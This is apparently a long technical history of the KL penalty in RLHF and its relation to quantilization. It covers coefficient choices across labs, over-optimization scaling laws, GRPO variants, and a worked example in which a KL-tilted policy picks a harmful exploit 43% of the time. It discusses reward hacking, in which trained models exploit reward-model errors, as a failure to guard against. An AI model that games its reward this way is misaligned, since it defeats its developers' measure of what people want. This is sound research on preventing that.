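Ziegler and colleagues describe their method as earlier reward learning plus pretrained models and KL regularization. They credit two papers by Jaques, one on music and one on dialogue. The dialogue paper came out in the summer of 2019, shortly before OpenAI's paper, so if the team chose the penalty early in the project, the music paper is the more likely source.

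The case that quantilization influenced the OpenAI team rests on the people involved. Three years earlier, Amodei and Christiano had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of safety research that cites Taylor's paper. They and their co-authors thank Taylor for helpful discussions, and the same list includes Geoffrey Irving, who later became an author of the 2019 paper. At least some of the OpenAI team had therefore very likely heard of quantilizers before they trained GPT-2 on human preferences.

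The survey doesn't suggest that they thought of quantilizers as a practical tool, though. It cites Taylor's paper only in a list of MIRI's work on very advanced AI, without explaining what a quantilizer is. Amodei and colleagues describe that work as more philosophical than their own and say that MIRI hadn't focused much on applications to modern machine learning.

They had an obvious place to do so in the survey's long discussion of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in ways the designer didn't intend. The survey warns that a learned reward function may be open to this if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension". That is a good description of what later happened with the sentiment classifier. The survey offers ten possible remedies, such as capping the reward, combining several rewards and deliberately planting weaknesses to catch an agent that exploits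 them, but none of them keeps the agent close to a trusted distribution of behaviour.

Amodei and colleagues come closer to the KL penalty when they discuss safe exploration, which is about preventing harm while an agent is still learning. They suggest training a baseline policy on human demonstrations and limiting how far the agent explores away from it. In the part on side effects, they suggest starting from a policy known to be safe and improving it. They connect this second idea with robust policy improvement and with reachability analysis, a technique from control theory. They don't mention Taylor in either place. Amodei and Christiano thus knew the general idea of staying near a trusted policy by 2016, and they associated it with ordinary research on control and reinforcement learning.

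In a passage on safety in the 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues argue that people and AI systems will need to communicate in natural language if people are to supervise complicated tasks, for example by judging debates between AI systems. They don't mention the KL penalty in this passage or present it as a safety measure. They explain its purposes where they describe the method, next to the formula.

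Amodei and Christiano had cited Taylor in 2016 in a paper for much the same machine learning audience, so they evidently didn't avoid citing work as a rule just because those readers might consider it speculative. The absence of Taylor's name from the 2019 paper's acknowledgements is less useful as evidence, because they don't name Jaques either, and her influence is certain.

The personal links show that quantilization could have influenced the decision and make it a little more likely that it did, but they don't show that the team needed it. The team already had a formula from Jaques's work, had watched an agent exploit a learned reward in Pong, and had seen in its own samples that an entropy bonus wasn't enough. If Taylor's idea played a part, it was probably as another reason to favor a term already in the literature. A first-hand account of how the team chose the term could change that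 assessment.

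## How strongly the penalty was applied, 2020 to 2026

In 2019 OpenAI steered some of its models to a target distance from the reference policy and gave others a fixed β. For the main results of OpenAI's next paper on human feedback, Stiennon and colleagues trained two summarizers, one with 1.3 billion parameters and one with 6.7 billion, using a fixed β of 0.05. They don't explain that choice, but they say they picked the learning rates after "small amounts of experimentation", so β may have come from trial runs too.

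A value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. The summarization reward was in log odds, and at a β of 0.05, one extra point of reward offsets the penalty for 20 nats of divergence.

The team used the penalty for two of the three reasons Ziegler and colleagues had given in 2019, to keep outputs varied and to keep them close to those the reward model was trained on. The third reason, keeping text coherent and on topic, mattered less once labelers were judging the whole summary.

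Stiennon and colleagues produced the over-optimization described earlier by training policies at a range of β values, and they asked people to judge each one. The garbled gymnastics summary came from a policy 250 nats from the reference. Averaged over the task's 48-token limit, that is 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times more likely under the trained policy than under the reference. The team doesn't connect these ratings with its choice of 0.05 for β, and the main runs used a later reward model, but a developer could use ratings like these to pick the β that people rated best.

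The penalty still allowed milder faults. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and length explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage. Some of the extra length was useful, since longer summaries can cover more of a post.

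### InstructGPT and human ratings

Ouyang and colleagues trained models with different values of the penalty coefficient β and had people rate the answers. Both 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Their default was 0.02, at which one point of reward offsets 50 nats of KL divergence.

They also tried a large β to fix a different problem. RLHF had made the models worse at some standard tests. On SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, the largest model scored 43.7 after RLHF, while the original GPT-3 had scored 64.3. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team used the original GPT-3 as the reference policy and raised β as high as 2. The reward dropped sharply, and the test scores still didn't fully recover.

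Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning worked much better and brought the largest model's score back up to 59.9. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the training prompts, which were mostly customer requests, so it does little to preserve abilities that those prompts don't require.

### Smaller coefficients at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic set the coefficient to 0.001, a fiftieth of the value OpenAI used for its 2020 summarizers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their policies typically stayed within a KL divergence of 100 nats from the reference, where the penalty is at most 0.1 points of reward. A response that scores 0.1 points higher than another is predicted to be preferred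 52.5% of the time.

As another way to watch for over-optimization, they split their comparison data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies against only the first. The two reward models gave similar scores early in training, but the second model's scores later fell behind, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the first. This happened sooner with small reward models than with large ones. The test can miss errors that both models share.

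Bai and colleagues also noticed that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. They explained this with an argument about small changes. If a policy gives a courteous reply half of the time, as in the earlier example, raising that share to 51% gives a KL divergence of 0.0002 nats, and raising it to 52% gives 0.0008. The second change doubles the gain in expected reward but quadruples the divergence, so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence.

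In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers used a β of 0.01 for their models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion. They said the penalty made training more stable and reduced reward hacking, but gave no reason for halving β in the larger models. They rescaled the rewards before applying the penalty, which helped to balance the two. During training, they tested the models on held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

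| System | β | Nats offset by one unit of reward | Developers' explanation of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summarizers (2020) | 0.05 | 20 | None |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 0.02 by default | 50 | Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | 0.001 | 1,000 | Very small, and perhaps unnecessary |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B (2023) | 0.01 | 100 | None |
| Llama 2, 34B and 70B (2023) | 0.005 | 200 | None |

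The unit is one point of log odds in the first three rows and one standard deviation of reward for Llama 2, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model by replacing the reward with β log [π(*y*)/ρ(*y*)] in the rule for fitting people's choices. Training raises this quantity for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so the reference policy and β are part of the loss.

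Developers still have to choose β in DPO. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compares values from 0.01 to 0.5 and finds that models trained with smaller values write longer answers. With a separate correction for length, models trained at 0.01 and 0.05 were further from the reference policy than models trained at 0.5 and won more comparisons, with answers of about the same length. Here, too, the researchers judged the values by how good the answers were.

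### Measuring over-optimization with an artificial judge

Human ratings are expensive, so it is hard to trace in detail how quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the "gold" model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could see when the gold score stopped rising.

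They optimized in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers from the reference policy and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and *a* and *b* for constants fitted separately for each method, the gain in gold reward was

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*).

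In both formulas the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = *a*/2*b*, and the gain falls to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*, where the divergence in nats is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Larger proxy models had a smaller *b*. In the best-of-*n* formula, halving *b* doubles the highest gold reward and quadruples the divergence at the peak. The best distance from the reference policy therefore depends on the quality of the reward model, and no single β or KL target suits every project.

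Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimize. A small change to a policy can affect the reward much more than a large one.

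They then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given distance from the initial policy, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to the initial policy, so its effect on the gold reward was like stopping the training early. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The team therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and that PPO's limits on each update also slow the policy's drift.

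This seems to conflict with InstructGPT, where a β of 0 gave poor ratings. The two findings are compatible if the unpenalized InstructGPT model was trained past its peak. Stopping it earlier might have worked as well as the penalty. With either method, the developer needs some measure of true quality to know how far the policy should go.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh feedback. Suppose developers cover the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, training a new reward model before each one. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by *b d* log *k*. The gold model's scores are the truth by definition, so it can't show what happens when the labels fail to match what people want.

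Later work extended the formulas but did not turn them into a rule for choosing β. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues had found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, and describes accurate scaling laws as a goal not yet reached.

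### What the OpenAI researchers took from quantilization

Gao and colleagues cite Taylor's quantilizer paper once, in a sentence on approaches for reducing over-optimization in general, next to the paper by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards. Gao's coauthors, Schulman and Hilton, had both worked on InstructGPT, so at least two InstructGPT authors knew of quantilizers by October 2022.

Gao and colleagues' citation shows that they saw quantilization as a remedy for the problem they were studying, but not that they used it to set the penalty, which they turned off in most of their experiments. Half of their paper is about best-of-*n* sampling, which is closely related to the quantilizer, yet they never mention the connection or the cost bound.

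Stiennon's summarization team had come even closer to Taylor's mathematics in 2020. According to Bai and colleagues, the team drew *N* samples, averaged the reward of the best *k*, and plotted this average against log(*N*/*k*). Sampling from the best *k* of *N* approximates a quantilizer with *q* = *k*/*N*, and log(*N*/*k*) is the quantilizer's KL divergence, ln(1/*q*). Both groups treated the method as rejection sampling, a standard technique in statistics. The summarization paper's 73 references include nothing on quantilizers. Researchers could therefore arrive at the formula without Taylor, so its appearance in their work is weak evidence of her influence.

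### Setting a limit from the tolerable cost

Developers using quantilization would choose the strength of optimization in a different order, first estimating how much harm the base distribution does and then deciding what multiple of that harm they could accept. If the acceptable multiple is *m*, they would set *q* = 1/*m*, which gives the quantilizer a KL divergence of ln *m* nats from the base distribution.

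For example, suppose that the reference policy gives a seriously harmful answer once in a million times.

| KL divergence (nats) | *q* | Highest possible multiple of the base cost | Highest possible rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 10% | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 403 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | about 22,000 | 1 in 45 |
| 13.8 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | Every answer |

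If the base model gives one harmful answer in a million, a developer who could accept one in 10,000 would choose a *q* of 1% and stop at 4.6 nats, even if ratings were still improving. At the 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used as targets in 2019, a quantilizer could give harmful answers up to 403 and 22,000 times as often as the base model. Beyond 13.8 nats, the bound gives no protection in this example because it would allow every answer to be harmful. These limits apply only to quantilizers, and a policy trained with a KL penalty can exceed them at the same divergence.

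None of the four teams justifies its β by estimating how often the reference policy does harm or by stating what multiple of that rate it would accept. Ouyang and colleagues compared ratings, which measure the average quality of answers and can easily miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers. The InstructGPT paper describes how the ratings varied with β and identifies the best range, so the evidence that the team did not set β from an estimate of harm is stronger than a missing citation. The evidence is weaker for the summarizers and Llama 2, because those teams give no reason for their values and could have had any.

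Taylor's rule is also hard to apply in practice to whole texts. A harmless change of style might make each token of a 200-token answer 10% more likely on average than under the reference policy. The changes add up to 19 nats, a cost multiple of about 190 million. A limit of 4.6 nats would rule out this change and many other improvements. Anthropic's policies, at up to 100 nats, were far outside the range where the cost bound is useful, and a developer who relied on the bound would have had to train a very different assistant.

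### Training on checkable answers

From 2024, developers increasingly trained models on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Using the group's average removes the need for a second network to predict rewards.

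GRPO also moves the KL penalty. As Lambert explains, RLHF with PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Most implementations estimate the divergence at each token with a formula that *ShorterBetter* (2025) credits to a 2020 proposal by John Schulman:

ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1,

where ρ and π are the probabilities of the chosen token under the reference and trained policies. In the earlier example, where training raises the share of courteous replies from 50% to 90%, the formula gives 0.143 for a courteous reply and 2.391 for a curt one. Their average over the trained policy's replies is 0.368 nats, the exact KL divergence. Unlike the simple log ratio, the estimate is never negative.

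An accurate estimate of the penalty doesn't guarantee the right effect on training, though. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the push that this term applies to each sampled token as β(ρ/π − 1), where a negative value makes the token less likely. The push is −0.9β for a token that has become 10 times as likely as under the reference, and only −0.999β for one that has become 1,000 times as likely. A penalty subtracted from the reward as a log ratio would contribute −2.3β and −6.9β, so it would resist extreme departures from the reference much more strongly.

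A short calculation shows why. Let ∇log π(*a*) be the change to the network's weights that raises the log-probability of token *a* fastest. Averaged over tokens that the current policy samples, the push is

Σ π(*a*) [ρ(*a*)/π(*a*) − 1] ∇log π(*a*) = Σ ρ(*a*) ∇log π(*a*).

The −1 drops out because the probabilities always add up to one. The remaining term gives the direction that most quickly reduces KL(ρ‖π), the divergence averaged over the reference policy's choices. The RLHF objective instead uses KL(π‖ρ), which is averaged over the trained policy's choices. So a GRPO run with this term has a somewhat different objective from KL control, and there is no reason to expect it to end at the exponentially tilted policy.

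### Moving the reference or removing the term

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes using a small KL coefficient, 0.001, to train a 32-billion-parameter model to reason. Every 400 steps, the team replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy. Each replacement weakens the pull towards the original model, as the earlier calculation for moving references showed.

Developers of ordinary RLHF often do something similar. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describes training in rounds and using the model at the start of each round as the new reference. If the developers also collect new comparisons, the reward model and the reference policy are both up to date when the round begins.

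According to the post-training survey, training with a fixed reference tends to stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence comes to dominate the objective. To let training continue, ProRL (Liu et al., 2025) periodically makes a recent version of the policy the new reference and restarts the optimizer. It keeps the penalty between resets. This treats the penalty mainly as a way to stabilize training, whereas a quantilizer's designer would want to limit the accumulated divergence itself.

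Other developers removed the KL penalty. Yu and colleagues argue in *DAPO* (2025) that RLHF should keep a model close to its starting point, but that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far away, so the restriction "is not necessary". They also used a reward that is harder to exploit than a learned one, a program that gives 1 point if the final answer matches the correct one and −1 otherwise. Their algorithm still clips each update, which limits how fast the model drifts but not how far.

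The argument for removing the penalty partly fits Taylor's reasoning, since a quantilizer is useful only when the stated reward leaves something out. Confident prose can raise a reward model's score but not an answer checker's. But an answer checker doesn't test whether the reasoning is honest or readable, or what the model would do with other prompts. Yu and colleagues justify the removal by what the model needs to learn, and don't claim that correct answers cover everything people want.

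*APO* (2025) tested removing the penalty on a model that reasons about images and text. Without it, the model did better at most steps and learned faster, which the paper attributed to greater freedom to explore ways of reasoning. *APO* kept the penalty but objected that GRPO applies the same β to every answer, including a rare correct answer to a very hard question, where the penalty holds back what the model should learn. Its method varies the weight with the difficulty of the question and relaxes it for the hardest ones.

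The coefficients in recent work on GRPO vary widely. *Through the Valley* (2025), on small models that learn to reason, uses 0.0001. *DeepTool* (May 2026) includes the KL term in its objective but sets the coefficient to 0. *ReviewGuard* (June 2026), which trains a model to assist with peer review, uses 0.1 with a frozen reference model "to prevent over-optimization" and preserve the model's existing abilities. *FIPO* (March 2026) uses DAPO, which has no KL penalty, as its main baseline, so some researchers now treat a method without the penalty as the standard for comparison.

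The penalty remains standard in RLHF itself. Lambert notes that developers often add other restraints to stabilize an experiment and then drop them from the next generation of models.

### Diversity and forgetting

Removing or weakening the penalty can affect abilities that the reward doesn't measure. For example, a model may settle on a single way of solving each problem. To prevent this, *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) proposes keeping a penalty but basing it on a different measure, either KL(ρ‖π) or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two policies with their average.

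The direction of the divergence matters because the usual KL penalty does little to preserve alternatives. Suppose the reference policy uses a certain solution method 10% of the time and the trained policy stops using it entirely, with nothing else changed. KL(π‖ρ) is only 0.105 nats, while KL(ρ‖π) is infinite. GRPO's usual term pushes KL(ρ‖π) down on average, but it acts only on tokens that the trained policy samples. Once the policy has almost abandoned a method, it rarely produces samples through which the term could restore it. The method in *The Choice of Divergence* avoids this problem by also using samples from the original model.

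Forgetting has become another reason to track the KL divergence. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) that compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. The further a model moved from its starting point on the new task, the worse it became at old ones, and the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions closer to the original model, even without an explicit penalty. This may help explain why developers can drop the penalty without destroying the model's other abilities.

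Lambert also describes experiments in which Chu and colleagues (2025) trained models to navigate streets and then changed the wording of the directions. Accuracy with the new wording rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning and fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

A larger β won't necessarily prevent forgetting, even though forgetting is linked to divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence averaged over the original model's outputs, while the RLHF penalty averages it over the trained model's outputs. When Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 100 times its default, InstructGPT still didn't recover all the performance it had lost.

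## Later readings of the penalty as inference and as quantilization

OpenAI's papers give practical reasons for the KL penalty, such as keeping text varied and within the range where the reward model works. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) nevertheless called its motivation "not widely understood" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They argued that training with the penalty amounts to Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. Others have described the penalty as a form of quantilization.

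### Why a perfect reward would still need a penalty

An objective made only of expected reward treats the language model as a policy that should find the best action. If one text scores higher than all others, the optimal policy writes that text every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They argue that neither better exploration nor a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would prevent it. The forum version of their paper gives the example of a model that earned one point for any text containing the word "Paris" and learned to repeat the word as often as it could, even though further mentions earned nothing.

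Taylor wanted to restrain an agent only because its utility function might be wrong. Korbak and colleagues would keep the penalty even with a perfect reward, because they want a model that can produce a range of good texts. For example, a model with a full distribution over answers can indicate how uncertain it is. In translation, the most likely output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples.

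In the Bayesian account, the reference policy is the prior and exp(*r*(*y*)/β) is the likelihood. The evidence is the assumption that the model writes well by the standard of the reward, not an observation in the usual sense. The posterior is the exponentially tilted policy, and with a small β, the reward counts as very strong evidence.

Training optimizes the policy to be as close as possible to this posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. When they can't compute a distribution directly, they look for the closest one in a family they can work with.

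Kappen and colleagues had noticed the same link with Bayes' rule in 2009, and Korbak and colleagues place their argument in the "control as inference" tradition. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved the result for language models, supplying a derivation that Ziegler and colleagues had left out. That omission helps explain the complaint about motivation, because OpenAI had listed what the penalty was for but hadn't explained why this measure of distance was the right one. The proof doesn't determine how large the penalty should be, and the same paper describes β as a parameter "without a clear meaning".

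### Choosing a target and reaching it

Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of the Bayesian account is that it separates choosing a target distribution from finding a way to sample from it. The target needn't weight texts by an exponential of their reward. For a chatbot that must never swear, developers could remove every text with a curse word from the reference distribution and scale up the rest in proportion, so the chatbot would otherwise write as before. To sample from this target, they could generate answers and discard any that contain a curse.

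A quantilizer also fits this scheme, although the paper doesn't mention quantilizers. In Bayesian terms, a quantilizer conditions on an action ranking in the top *q*.

Korbak and colleagues support this by comparing methods that use only reinforcement learning or only distribution matching. Reinforcement learning without a KL term produces degenerate text. Generative distributional control, which minimizes a KL divergence from a chosen target but isn't reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of reinforcement learning with the penalty. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

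The comparison is good evidence that a sensible target prevents collapse, but weaker evidence that developers want this particular posterior, since Gao and colleagues later found that stopping early gave the same gold reward as the penalty. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain why reward rises with the square root of KL divergence, and that it gives little guidance on settings such as β.

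They also write that the Bayesian account explains where the penalty "comes from", by which they mean that the term turns reward maximization into matching a target. This explanation is logical rather than historical, and for the history of the objective they cite Jaques's papers on music and dialogue.

### Replies from people who had used the penalty

The forum version of the paper drew several replies about whether closeness to existing data is valuable in itself. One appears to be by Paul Christiano, an author of all three OpenAI papers, since another participant refers to a very similar argument as Paul's. He thought that developers should often aim for a policy with no randomness, which picks the output that looks best. He saw staying near the distribution of web text as more of a stopgap. If developers want ten different answers, they can reward variety directly.

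He valued the KL term mainly for two other reasons. It keeps the model exploring, and it makes the policy change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up. He added, more tentatively, that a human overseer might also need time to keep up. If the comment is Christiano's, it is the closest thing to testimony from the 2019 team about why the penalty is useful. It doesn't mention quantilizers, and it is about how fast the policy changes, whereas a quantilizer limits the total departure from the base distribution, however slowly the agent gets there. But the comment was written years after the 2019 work and doesn't describe how the team chose the term.

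Jacob Hilton, who worked on InstructGPT, expected that any reasonable way of controlling how much the policy changes would work at the time, because developers were optimizing their policies only a little. He wrote that PPO's own limit on each update could, with suitable settings, replace the penalty entirely. His experiments with Gao and Schulman later that year supported this, at least for the gold reward at a given distance.

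The commenter who worried about "Goodharting on bad feedback" disagreed with treating the penalty as a stopgap, because they doubted that people would ever give good feedback on questions such as whether an answer is true. The commenter also wanted the trained model to be a conditional version of the original, one that predicts text given some information about that text. But a high reward may not determine what that information is, since feedback that favors helpful answers fits both text by a helpful assistant and text by someone pretending to be helpful.

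One of the post's authors replied that web text might already be roughly in line with human preferences. The prior would then help steer the model toward text people prefer, and the reward model would need to be accurate only on texts similar to web text. A quantilizer relies on its base distribution in much the same way, but the paper begins by noting that pretrained models reproduce the offensive and dishonest parts of their training data, so such a prior isn't a safe base distribution.

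Other participants doubted that variety was worth preserving. One wrote that a weather forecaster should spread probability over several outcomes, but someone who can find the shortest path through a maze should take it. By the end, the discussion was about what a language model is for. Closeness to human text may be part of the goal if the model is a store of human knowledge, but it is useful only as a means if the model is an agent that acts in the world.

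### When the comparison with quantilization appeared

It isn't clear who first called the KL penalty a form of quantilization. Carey didn't discuss the penalty in 2019. In 2022, three years after OpenAI adopted the penalty, Gao and colleagues tested it and cited Taylor in the same paper, but they didn't equate it with quantilization. Someone may have made the comparison earlier in a forum or in conversation.

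The most direct comparison appears in a forum comment that describes the KL penalty as a more mathematically elegant version of quantilization. The comment probably dates from 2024 or later, since it mentions coding agents finishing a task and waiting for further instructions. In the commenter's view, both methods start from a distribution known to be reasonably safe and optimize it only to a limited degree. The commenter thinks the field adopted this protection by accident, since developers kept the penalty because outputs degenerated without it, and most weren't thinking about alignment. Because nobody chose the protection deliberately, developers might later remove it, or weaken it by using the model from each training stage as the reference for the next.

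The part about mush fits the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got in 2019. But Jaques and colleagues and, later, Ouyang and colleagues meant the penalty to limit the exploitation of a faulty reward, so it wasn't only an accidental safeguard, even if they weren't trying to build a quantilizer.

Another forum commenter argued that the important part of Taylor's work was the theorem that no policy gets more utility than a quantilizer under the same worst-case cost limit. The commenter did not consider staying near a safe policy the important part, and noted that RLHF also has a term for that. The commenter added that best-of-*n* sampling and an exact KL-penalized optimum are each optimal by other criteria, and that PPO in practice often fails to reach the best trade-off between reward and divergence.

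This second position fits the earlier literature better, since Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that an agent stay near a trusted policy, without attributing the idea to Taylor. If her distinctive contribution is the theorem, the methods' similarity matters less than whether a KL-penalized policy has the same protection against hidden costs.

Research papers usually justify the penalty without mentioning quantilization. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on training models to imitate best-of-*n* sampling, credits the penalty with reducing forgetting and reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text unrelated to the 2018 survey of that name, says only that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Taylor shared that worry about errors, but neither explanation uses her argument about bounded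 cost.

### The same divergence with different results

A small example shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose a reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a better answer 9.9% of the time and a harmful exploit 0.1% of the time. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 10, so the reward model mistakenly scores the exploit far above the other two.

The exploit and the better answer together make up exactly 10% of the reference distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer samples only from these two and multiplies both probabilities by 10, giving the exploit 1% and the better answer 99%. Its KL divergence from the reference distribution is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

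The exponentially tilted policy reaches the same divergence when β is about 1.49. Multiplying each reference probability by exp(*r*/β) gives weights of about 0.900, 0.194 and 0.825, which sum to 1.919. The third weight belongs to the exploit, so the policy chooses it with probability 0.825/1.919, or 43%.

Best-of-10 returns the exploit whenever it appears among the ten draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or 1.0%. It returns an ordinary answer only if all ten draws are ordinary, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%.

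| Policy | Ordinary answer | Better answer | Exploit | KL (nats) | Expected proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.30 | 1.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| KL penalty, β ≈ 1.49 | 46.9% | 10.1% | **43.0%** | 2.30 | 4.40 |
| KL penalty, β ≈ 1.79 | 67.2% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 0.89 | 2.12 |
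| KL penalty, β ≈ 4.28 | 86.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% | 0.02 | 0.22 |

If the exploit does 1,000 units of hidden harm, the expected harm is 1 unit under the reference policy, 10 under the quantilizer and 430 under the KL-penalized policy with the same divergence as the quantilizer. Best-of-10 has a smaller divergence than the quantilizer, so the fifth row is a fairer comparison for it. Even at a divergence of 0.89 nats, the KL-penalized policy chooses the exploit a fifth of the time.

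A larger β can reduce the probability of the exploit to 1%, but then the probability of the better answer rises only from 9.9% to 12.1%. The quantilizer raises the better answer's probability to 99% with the same chance of the exploit. The tilted policy's probabilities depend on the size of each reward, and here the exploit mistakenly receives the largest one.

The example is deliberately unfavorable to the penalty. If the output with a reward of 10 were a rare and excellent answer, the tilted policy would do better, because it would produce that answer often while the quantilizer would still produce it only 1% of the time. A policy trained in practice may also fall short of the exact optimum, as OpenAI's did in 2019.

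### Limits on the average and on the largest ratio

Both methods maximize the same expected reward but limit different quantities. The tilted policy has the highest expected reward of any policy with the same or lower KL divergence, which is an average of log density ratios. The quantilizer has the highest expected reward of any policy whose density ratio never exceeds 1/*q*.

If no ratio exceeds 1/*q*, the average of the logs can't exceed ln(1/*q*). Every policy that satisfies the quantilizer's limit therefore satisfies the KL limit of ln(1/*q*), but many policies that satisfy the KL limit violate the quantilizer's. The tilted policy can therefore increase the proxy reward further, reaching 4.40 in the example, compared with the quantilizer's 1.09. The tilted policy makes the exploit 430 times as likely as under the reference, but the logarithm of 430 is only about 6. Weighted by the exploit's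 43% share, that contributes 2.61 nats, and the ordinary answer subtracts 0.31 because it is now less likely.

A KL limit does restrict how common a rare output can become, though only loosely. If an output has probability *p* under the reference policy and *P* after training, then

*P* ln(*P*/*p*) + (1 − *P*) ln[(1 − *P*)/(1 − *p*)] ≤ KL(π‖ρ).

With *p* at 0.1% and a divergence of 2.30 nats, *P* can be at most 43.2%. The tilted policy in the example nearly reaches this limit. If the reference policy produces an output once in a million times, a policy with the same divergence can produce it about 20% of the time, while a 0.1-quantilizer can produce it at most once in 100,000 times. Because an output can be arbitrarily rare and its harm correspondingly large, a limit on divergence does not keep expected cost within a fixed multiple of the reference policy's for every possible cost function.

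The forum comment that called the penalty an elegant version of quantilization is right about one mathematical connection. Suppose a policy may choose only outputs in the top fraction *q*, and write ρ_q for the quantilizer's distribution. Its divergence from the reference is then

KL(π‖ρ) = ln(1/*q*) + KL(π‖ρ_q).

The second term is zero only when the policy is the quantilizer, so the quantilizer is the closest policy to the base distribution, by KL divergence, that always picks from the top fraction. The tilted policy is the closest one that reaches a given average reward, and it can do so by combining many ordinary answers with a few that have extreme scores.

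### Best-of-*n* between the two

Best-of-*n* sampling has a cost bound much like the quantilizer's. An output can be selected only if it appears among the *n* draws, which happens with probability at most *n* times its reference probability. The density ratio therefore never exceeds *n*, so the expected value of any non-negative hidden cost is at most *n* times its expected value under the reference policy.

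Sessa and colleagues derived the exact probabilities. When no single output is common, the density ratio of an output is close to

*n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹,

where *u* is its rank, the share of reference outputs that score no higher. For best-of-10, an output at the very top becomes 10 times as likely and one in the middle becomes about 0.02 times as likely. The quantilizer has a sharp cut-off, while best-of-*n* reduces the probabilities of lower-ranked outputs gradually.

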